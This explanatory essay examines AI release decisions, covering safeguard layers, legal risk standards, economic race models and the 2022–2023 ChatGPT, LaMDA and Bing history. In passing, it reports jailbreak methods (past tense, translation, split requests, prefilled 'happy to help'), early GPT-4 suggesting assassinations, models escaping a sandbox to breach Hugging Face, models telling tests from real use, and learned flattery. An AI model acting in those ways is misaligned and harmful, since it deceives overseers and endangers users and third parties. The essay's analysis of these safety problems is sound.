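# Should AI companies constrain powerful systems? Calculated risk in chatbot releases

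## What constraining an AI system means, and when a risk is calculated

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with its user in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The companies that build these systems mostly decide for themselves when a new one is safe enough to release, how far to restrict it and when to withdraw it. Their decisions also affect people who don't use chatbots, because a system that writes working software can help a criminal write malware.

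Two claims about release decisions recur. One is that a company should control a powerful system as far as possible, and withhold it if it cannot. The other is that every release carries some risk, and that a company may take a calculated one. Most people would agree with both, partly because both are vague. They leave open what counts as possible and who calculates the risk. The answers depend on what the company is releasing and how it can limit the system.

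### Model, chatbot and agent

Every chatbot runs on a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and software adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and with ratings of its answers.

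GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and access to the web. The distinction matters because a developer can change the filters around a model without retraining it.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person usually has to act on it before it causes harm. An agent can act directly, for example by deleting files, which leaves people less time to step in.

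### What release can mean

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, and it usually begins before public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The internal version may also be less constrained than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies keep for research. It also points out that an internal system may be able to run code on company servers, which a public chatbot cannot do. So withholding a model from the public does not remove its risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

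Restricted access means that the company lets only selected users have access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a group of companies that could use it to repair their own products first. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* called the approach sensible but expected rivals to build models with similar hacking abilities sooner or later, which would make the protection temporary.

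A general release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. People use it through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can still tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off.

A company that releases a model's weights gives up control over the model. Anyone can download it, run it on a private machine and alter it. Researchers can study its internals, small firms can adapt it to a neglected language, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to a third party. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will deter casual misusers but do little to stop determined ones.

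### The constraints, in the order they act

A developer can first filter the training data. If it removes papers on dangerous viruses, for example, the model may never acquire knowledge that later safeguards would have to keep from users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising, including for open-weight models, and as more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. However, filters make mistakes on such large datasets, and whether a text is harmful often depends on who is reading it. Developers can also try to suppress a dangerous ability after training, a technique called unlearning. So far it is fragile, and it removes some legitimate uses along with the harmful ones.

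Developers next train the model to refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer, including a polite "no" to a request for a bomb recipe. This stops users who ask outright, but it has been much weaker against those who disguise the request by putting it in the past tense, translating it into Swahili or Morse code, or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Developers collect such tricks (one project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks) and train the next model to resist them. Many leading models now resist most of the old tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. Training on human approval can also teach models to flatter users, since people tend to approve of flattery.

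A classifier is a separate model that blocks requests and answers it rates as dangerous. It can catch what the main model should have refused, and it works well against accidental harm and ordinary misuse. But it needs extra computing power, some attacks get past it, and it may miss a harmful project spread over several conversations that each look harmless.

Limits on users and tools do not depend on judging each sentence. The developer can check a customer's identity before granting access to a dangerous capability. It can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access, or require human approval before the agent acts. Identity checks, however, do not stop a trusted user who later turns malicious. Human approvers are slow and tend to trust the machine too much. Agents can also escape sandboxes. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model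 over safety concerns* reports that two models OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face.

Once people are using a system, its developer can monitor it by looking for patterns across many conversations and inspecting the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The developer can also ban accounts. Much of this happens after the fact, and a reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) wrote, "Detection is not prevention." The index, in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, was produced for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The chain of thought may also become less informative. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that advanced models may do more of their computation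 without showing it.

The last resort is to withdraw the model, which can happen quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026. Withdrawal prevents further harm through the developer's own service, but it cannot retrieve answers that people have already saved, and it disrupts every business that relied on the model. A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has released openly.

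Developers stack layers of safeguards because each layer misses some dangerous requests. How much this helps depends on whether the layers miss the same ones. If refusals, a classifier and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one in a thousand. But a disguise that gets a request past the refusals may well get it past the classifier too. If the same requests get past every layer, the combined miss rate is still one in ten.

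### Control as far as possible

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the Guardian on 2 April 2023 that a developer must show that its AI system poses no unreasonable risk. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks earlier. *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), a notice from Russell's own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises his article as arguing that governments must step in if the big technology firms refuse to see the risks.

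Under Russell's rule, uncertainty about a system's danger counts against release, whereas it would favour release if critics had to prove the danger. This matters because such uncertainty is normal. Testers who find no dangerous behaviour have not shown that the danger is low, especially if they had little time or access. The rule's weak point is the word "unreasonable", which spares developers the impossible task of proving zero risk but doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

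In September 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. His rule is stricter than Russell's in one respect, because it applies before training and so would cover internal deployment. It is also narrower, because a model can stay under human control and still help a human do harm. The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down.

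Taken literally, constraining an AI system "as far as possible" means adding every constraint that is technically possible, whatever the cost. An economist might instead add constraints until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. British safety law has long used a standard between the two, "reasonably practicable", which courts and inspectors have had to apply.

The standard goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives two extreme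 examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between, but it holds that the greater the risk, the more a firm must be willing to spend per unit of benefit. The legal basis is less clear-cut, since *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act, which does not define "reasonably practicable", as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, from a trade magazine for safety professionals, notes.

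An invented example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose a chatbot has a one in 1,000 chance of causing £2 billion of damage. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the damage, is £2 million. Suppose also that any one of three safeguards would eliminate that risk.

| Cost of the safeguard | As far as technically possible | As far as reasonably practicable | Until cost exceeds harm prevented |
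|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | Required | Required | Required |
| £3 million | Required | Required, unless the company shows gross disproportion | Not required |
| £400 million | Required | Probably not required | Not required |

The British standard governs workplaces, but parts of it apply well to chatbot releases. HSE tells its inspectors to count risks to the public as well as to employees, to ignore whether a particular firm can afford a safety measure, and not to assume that a practice is good enough because the whole industry follows it. An AI start-up under such a rule could not justify leaving out a safety measure by saying that it lacked the money or that its competitors left it out too.

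This weighing is hard to apply to AI. A mining engineer has records of roof falls, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. HSE also acknowledges that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, which are the events that worry people most about frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

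A simpler problem with the literal reading is that risk from an activity never falls to zero unless the activity stops, as HSE reminds its staff. A chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, and lesser constraints also reduce usefulness. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told CBS News of a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult. Anyone who wants control no matter how much usefulness is lost is in effect asking for a ban. A ban may be the right policy for some systems, but it needs a separate argument.

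### When a risk is calculated

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic says that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its own decision to develop it anyway "a calculated bet". It reasons that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier.

Is that a calculation? "Calculated risk" has no agreed definition in this debate, and people often use it to mean little more than a risk taken on purpose. Ordinary risk management suggests something stricter. A company that calls its release a calculated risk should be able to show four things:

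1. It identified the hazards beforehand, meaning the ways in which the system could cause harm.
2. It estimated how probable each harm was and how large it would be.
3. It compared the benefits with the alternatives, including a later release, a narrower one and none.
4. Someone is answerable for the result and has the power to reverse the decision.

Companies do most of their visible work on identifying hazards. They hire red teams, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they run evaluations for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Estimating the risk is much harder, because test results before release predict real-world behaviour poorly and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A rough range can still count as an estimate if the company gives its reasons, unlike a bare assurance that the model is safe.

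Comparisons with the alternatives often measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. This is reasonable, since withholding information that is in every library protects nobody. But if each company adds only a little risk to what its rivals have already released, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem about open weights.

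Anthropic's bet is only a comparison of alternatives. It assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless, without giving a probability, and that assumption would support building almost anything. Deciding whether to release a particular model on a particular day requires a separate calculation.

Several companies have trouble showing who has the power to reverse a decision. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. Russell sat on the institute's grading panel, so its assessment is not neutral. A release of open weights can never fully meet the condition that someone be able to reverse it, so the developer has to get the other three conditions right the first time.

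A company could do all of this conscientiously and still face the main objection to calculated risk, that the people who calculate it are often not the people who get hurt. The developer of an image generator collects the revenue, while the harm falls on a woman whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude, and who never agreed to any terms of service. When harms fall on outsiders, arrive late or are hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money preventing them, and even an honest calculation can favour release. A British mine owner's calculation had to satisfy a court, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, an AI developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

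## How delay, liability and a rival change the release decision

Suppose a company could test a new chatbot for one more month before releasing it. Users would go without a useful product for that month and the company without its profit, but a disaster would become less likely. The extra month is worth it to society as long as

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > benefit users forgo + profit the company forgoes.

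A company left to itself does a different sum. It counts only the share of the harm that it will have to pay for, through lawsuits or lost customers. It leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. It also adds a cost that society can ignore, the lead it would lose to a rival, because the rival gains what the company loses. So the company waits another month only while

its share of the harm × fall in the probability × size of the harm > its profit forgone + the lead it loses.

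### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. A chatbot could cause a single disaster costing $10bn. The probability is 10% if the company releases the chatbot immediately, and each month of testing halves that. A month's delay costs users $100m in forgone benefit and the company $50m in profit.

| Month of testing | Probability of harm | Expected harm averted | 15% of that |
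|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% to 5% | $500m | $75m |
| Second | 5% to 2.5% | $250m | $37.5m |
| Third | 2.5% to 1.25% | $125m | $18.8m |
| Fourth | 1.25% to 0.63% | $62.5m | $9.4m |
| Fifth | 0.63% to 0.31% | $31.3m | $4.7m |

Each month costs society $150m, so society should wait two months. The third would cost more than the $125m of harm it averts.

Now suppose the company expects to pay for 15% of any harm. Waiting costs the company itself $50m a month, so it releases after one month. If it also has a rival, and each month of delay costs it a further $100m of its lead, the first month of waiting would cost it $150m and save it $75m in expected payments for harm. It therefore releases at once. Counting both the expected harm and the cost of waiting, society is $450m worse off than if the company had waited two months.

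The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. A government could respond by making companies pay for all the harm their releases cause, or by making every company wait so that nobody loses a lead.

| Situation | Share of harm the company pays | Cost to it of a month's delay | Months it waits |
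|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 15% | $50m | 1 |
| Rival | 15% | $150m | 0 |
| Rival, full liability | 100% | $150m | 2 |
| Common rule removes the lost lead | 15% | $50m | 1 |
| Common rule and full liability | 100% | $50m | 4 |

Full liability restores the two-month wait only because the $100m lead the company fears losing happens to equal the $100m of user benefit it ignores. Without the rival, a fully liable company waits four months, which is slightly worse for society than waiting one. The common rule in the table only removes the lost lead, so the company goes back to waiting one month. A rule could instead fix the wait at two months, but then the regulator would have to do the calculation itself.

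### The Learned Hand rule

American negligence law uses a similar calculation. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge called the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The man in charge of the barge had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

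Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that barges were constantly moving in a crowded wartime harbour, and that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The barge company therefore could not recover all its losses from the sinking.

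Testing reduces the risk from a chatbot but doesn't eliminate it, so the right side of the formula should be the harm that the extra testing would avert. In the invented example, a company would be negligent if it skipped the second month of testing, which would cost $150m and avert $250m of harm. It would not be negligent if it skipped the third, which would cost the same but avert only $125m. Under the British "reasonably practicable" test, the company might have to do the third month as well, because $150m is not grossly out of proportion to $125m.

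A negligence rule has one advantage over making the company pay for all harm. A company that has taken enough care owes nothing, so it has no reason to delay release for a fourth month. But the court has to measure the burden correctly. If it counted the lost lead as well as the lost user benefit and profit, the burden would be $250m a month. That equals the harm averted by the second month, so skipping that month would no longer be negligent. The court would also have to work out, after the accident, how likely the harm had seemed to the company on the day of release.

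### Where the sum fails

The 10% and the halving are both guesses for a real chatbot, and the release decision depends heavily on the 10%. If the true figure were 1%, the first month of delay would avert only $50m of expected harm, and society should release at once. If it were 40%, society should wait four months.

The company may also estimate the probability differently from everyone else. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), an economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed, assumes that developers are more optimistic than the public and finds that a tax equal to the harm then fails. In the invented example, a fully liable company with a rival might put the initial probability at 1%. It would expect the first month of delay to save it $50m and cost it $150m, so it would release at once. A regulator could raise the tax to offset the optimism,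 but only if it knew what the company really believed.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator decide in two stages. It first either allows the release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, then uses what it learns to permit a wider release or order a withdrawal. In their model, harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users, while the chance of learning something grows more slowly, so a small trial offers more chance of learning per unit of harm than a large one. This suits harms that take many users, such as political polarisation, much better than it suits cyberattacks, for which one malicious customer in the trial may be enough.

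Liability also works only if the company can pay. If it has only $1bn, a $10bn disaster costs it $1bn before it goes bankrupt, so it bears 10% of the loss even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. The first month of testing then saves it $50m. If it has a rival, it releases at once, as it would have before the law changed. Insurance could cover part of the shortfall, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

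In an earlier version of their paper, under the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that when companies have limited liability, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome if tests are cheap, while regulatory approval alone is insufficient. The 2026 version relies on approval after a trial. Governments should be slow to copy either policy, because the same three economists reached different ones from two versions of a model.

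Testing before release is worth more when the company can't reverse the release. Suppose the company could spot trouble and switch the chatbot off in time to prevent half of the $10bn in harm. The first month of testing would then avert $250m and the second $125m, so society should wait only one month. If the company publishes the weights, it can't switch the chatbot off, and society should wait two months, as before. This calculation leaves out part of the value of waiting, because testing may reveal that the chatbot is far more dangerous than anyone thought, and a company that has waited can still decide not to release it.

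Whether to delay a release depends on how people learn about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two papers from 2024. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a case in which society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which favours delay. Joshua Gans studied one in which society learns by using the technology, and found that this can justify faster adoption if society can reverse it. Altman made a similar case for releasing AI in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, saying the only way to deal with the risks properly was "to ship product and learn". That argument is much weaker for a system that might help someone make a pathogen than for a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice.

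### If a rival would cause the harm anyway

A company may argue that waiting achieves nothing because a rival is about to release something just as dangerous. This argument about marginal risk is better than it may sound, because the benefit of waiting depends on how much harm this company's delay would prevent. Suppose that in four cases out of five, anyone who could cause the disaster with this chatbot could cause the same one with a rival's. The first month of delay then prevents $100m of expected harm instead of $500m, and society itself should prefer an immediate release. By contrast, losing its lead gives only the company a reason to hurry.

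A rival's release weakens the case for delaying a chatbot only if the rival would cause the same harm anyway. If a rival's chatbot is giving its users dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does so harms additional people.

The argument that a rival will release anyway also fails when every company uses it. Two companies might each have a chatbot that could enable the same $10bn disaster, and each might release at once because it expects the other to. If both waited a month instead, the expected harm would fall by $500m. Even if delaying two chatbots cost society twice as much as delaying one, the month would cost only $300m. Neither company can secure that gain alone, so both can make the wrong decision even if each estimates its own marginal risk correctly.

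*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem for three companies. The paper is about how fast companies develop AI, but the reasoning also applies to release dates. Under a common rule, all three companies would wait another month if doing so reduced the cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company racing the others would wait only if the reduction were at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from ignoring the risk it imposes on the others, and 7.5 from the contest for the market.

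The 7.5 follows from Gan's decision to set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, so it is not a measurement. The common rule also maximises the companies' joint value, which leaves out users' gains and outsiders' losses.

Gan finds that if one company slows down a little, its rivals don't respond in the baseline case. If it slows down a lot, they slow down too, but by less. The industry gets some of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, but much less than all of it. If the commercial prize is smaller, rivals may even speed up. These results support a company's claim that its restraint would achieve little, but not the stronger claim that it would achieve nothing.

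A company can also change the marginal risk by choosing who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a preprint on AI and cyberattacks, uses a game to compare a public release with one that goes to defenders first and leaves attackers a generation behind. If the release is public and both sides gain equally from better models, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 0.34 with Mythos. The defenders' overall position barely changes, because they have the better model too. In this game, the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the newest model is.

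### Two models of a race

In the invented example, the rival's behaviour was fixed. Game theorists let both sides choose, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute nine years before ChatGPT. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A safety level of 0.7 gives the winner's AI a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's enmity is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if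 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

A team that knows nobody's ability, including its own, is more likely to win if it cuts safety a little, and this matters more the greater the enmity. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and loss balance when safety equals the spread of ability divided by (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when the spread of ability is 1, so that dropping all safety is worth as much as the largest possible difference in ability.

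| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that finds out it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety.

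The model describes one race with one winner. Chatbot companies release new versions every few months, and customers can switch, so losing one round is rarely as bad as a disaster, which would put enmity well below 1. The model also leaves out timing, because each team chooses its safety level only once, and then the race ends.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies that start work at the same time and each choose a release date. The paper is a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete" and has not been peer reviewed. In the model, quality improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better product does less harm. The company that releases first takes the larger share of the market, 70% in Qi's numerical example. Neither company pays for any harm.

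Each company would like to wait for a better product, but its rival may then release just before it does. Both therefore move their release dates earlier, until being first with a poor product is worth no more than being second with a good one. In Qi's example, which uses arbitrary units of time, both companies release at 0.38, while the best date for society is 2.64.

A single company with no rival would wait until 2.40 even though it pays for none of the harm, because a better product earns more. Rivalry therefore accounts for nearly all the hurry in this example. This result depends heavily on the assumption that quality and safety improve together. The assumption may hold for a chatbot that makes things up, since customers dislike that too, but it fails for a model that gets better at hacking as it gets better at programming. Gan makes the opposite assumption to Qi's, that danger rises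 with capability.

Qi also compares four policies. A minimum quality standard achieves the best date, 2.64, if the regulator sets it correctly. Voluntary pledges move the date to 2.40, but only if they are credible, and in the proof a credible pledge makes early release impossible. A tax equal to the harm moves the date only to 0.78 because it doesn't remove the advantage of releasing first. Mandatory waiting periods come last, and Qi argues that they are worse than no policy because companies would rush to announce a finished product to start the waiting period.

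This last result should not count against proposals for waiting periods. It holds only if development stops on the day of the announcement, and Qi accepts that a delay would improve quality if companies could keep working. There is also a mistake in the proof. The delay multiplies both sides of the equation for the announcement date by the same factor, so it cancels out, and companies would announce on the date they would otherwise have released. They would therefore sell the same product later, whereas Qi concludes that they would sell a worse one on the same date.

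Finally, Qi finds that companies release earlier when they have more rivals. The first company to release keeps its 70% regardless of the number of rivals, and the others divide the remaining 30%, so coming second gets worse with each new entrant. The effect would be weaker if newcomers also took customers from the leader. Qi cites the new models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released within about two weeks of each other in November 2025. These releases fit the prediction that rivals release together, but they don't show that any company released too early.

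*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies conditions in which rivals hold back without any rule requiring it. In the paper's model, two companies can speed up or pause at any time, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading company pauses at some point to let safety work or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. The companies hold back to protect their own profits, so a harm that falls only on outsiders would not give them this reason to pause.

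Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, each team chooses once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep responding to each other. A company that can hide its progress has time to build a lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break a mutual pause.

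## ChatGPT, Google's unreleased chatbot and Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

In the autumn of 2022 three companies had chatbots that could hold a long conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November. Google had announced its chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had let outsiders try only narrow demonstrations of it. Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on users in India. By the end of March 2023 the public was using chatbots from all three.

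### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that a team at OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022, mainly because conversations would supply the human feedback the company needed to improve its models. The first testers were lukewarm and didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried making expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but it lacked the data and went back to ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn he hadn't known whether releasing ChatGPT would work.

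Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had doubts too. In *Head of ChatGPT Admits She Had Concerns About Releasing It Publicly*, Harrison Dupré quotes her telling Time magazine that the company had "some trepidation about putting it out there". She didn't explain why, though she did say that the chatbot might make up facts. In an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm, she said the worry in the final week was that ChatGPT "wasn't good enough", so at least some of the nervousness was about the product failing.

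OpenAI already knew that the model invented things. Businesses had been using the underlying technology through an API for months. Murati told the Associated Press that this had given the company "high confidence" about the model's limitations (the interview also appeared as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*). A small, trusted group had also tried the chatbot itself.

OpenAI had also seen how badly a stronger model could behave. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who spent two months of 2022 testing GPT-4 for the company, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the early version did anything he asked. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinations and named targets. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused to say how to kill as many people as possible, but complied when Labenz started its answer for it with "happy to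 help".

Labenz asked staff whether they had a plan for controlling the model, and they wouldn't tell him. He took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but hadn't tried it. OpenAI removed him from the testing programme soon afterwards.

ChatGPT partly reassured Labenz. OpenAI had built it on GPT-3.5, a weaker model, and when he tried his old prompts he found the safeguards far better than those he had tested before. He concluded that OpenAI was using the weaker model to try out its safeguards. Murati similarly told a16z that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, planned to spend six months making it safer, and wanted feedback on ChatGPT to help with that. Both were looking back after ChatGPT's success, and Labenz's company was an OpenAI customer, but OpenAI did hold GPT-4 back until March 2023, which fits such a plan.

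OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry. Harrison Dupré cites a New York Times report that staff got only two weeks to prepare the launch, apparently so that OpenAI would be first to market. Documents that Kahn saw projected a loss of $544.5m for 2022 on revenue of under $30m. OpenAI was raising money at the time, but called the timing of the launch a coincidence.

### Who approved it

Murati and Brockman both describe the launch as OpenAI's decision without saying who made it. The nonprofit board that was supposed to oversee the company did not make that decision. Helen Toner, then a director, said on a podcast in 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Silicon UK reported.

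Two directors later gave evidence about this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial, reported that Toner had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Tasha McCauley testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had failed to tell the board of the decision to launch. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman should have told the board about ChatGPT.

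Altman may not have consulted the board about ChatGPT because he thought the release was minor. OpenAI called it a "research preview" of technology that customers already had, and Altman said afterwards that he had expected about a tenth of the hype. But the directors could only judge whether the release was minor if somebody told them about it. According to Fortune (2024), Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in the Economist that year that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

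### Releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. Murati said in her Associated Press interview that a developer can't find all of a system's weaknesses in a lab, so the system needs controlled, low-risk "contact with reality". Altman added in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that mistakes do less damage while systems are weak, and that a gradual series of releases gives the public and governments time to adapt. On this view, a company that keeps its work secret until the system is powerful will rely on safeguards that few people have tried to break, in a society that hasn't prepared for the system.

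Releasing ChatGPT showed OpenAI how people would use the chatbot and how many would want to, which it could not have discovered in private. Within 24 hours users were debugging code with it, asking it medical questions and getting it to do their homework, and within five days more than a million people had tried it. Some harms, such as mass cheating at school, hardly exist until a product is popular. OpenAI already knew that the chatbot invented facts and that its safeguards could be beaten, although the public found many more ways to beat them in a few days than a small team was likely to.

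A company may learn about a fault without fixing it. As a GPT-4 tester, Labenz had submitted a prompt that told the model to pose as a criminal who would go to jail if caught, and to trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name. GPT-4 still complied when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Labenz reported the problem again after each update. A version released that November refused the prompt but complied with a less blatant one.

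Altman's point about society adapting has more support. In March 2023, less than four months after the launch, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and politicians who had ignored language models began asking about them. A research paper probably would not have prompted either reaction.

The main objection is that an early release also makes rivals hurry, which leaves everyone less time to adapt. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10bn more in OpenAI in January 2023, and Kahn describes a "feeding frenzy" among investors. Microsoft released Bing Chat a few weeks later, and 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* took this as evidence that the race was intensifying and that companies might deploy systems before they were ready.

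In early 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that OpenAI's money and research had sped up the field, and tried to estimate how much time had been lost. He noted that forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years to learn to control AI instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. One commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months, and another thought that working on weak AI was the only way to learn anything useful.

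Nobody can say how much of the change in the forecast was due to ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT brought dangerous systems forward by a year, releasing it early was justified only if the lessons improved safety more than a year of other safety research would have. OpenAI cited the lessons in its argument for early release but did not account for the lost year.

### Google's restraint and how it ended

Google had more to lose from a chatbot that made things up. People relied on its search engine for correct answers, and search brought in about 60% of its revenue. CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had already left in 2021 after failing to persuade executives to release it,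 according to the Wall Street Journal. They founded a rival company, Character.AI.

ChatGPT increased the disadvantage of waiting, just as the rival does in the previous section's invented example, but it did not make LaMDA more accurate. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red". In January 2023 the New York Times described a company presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews.

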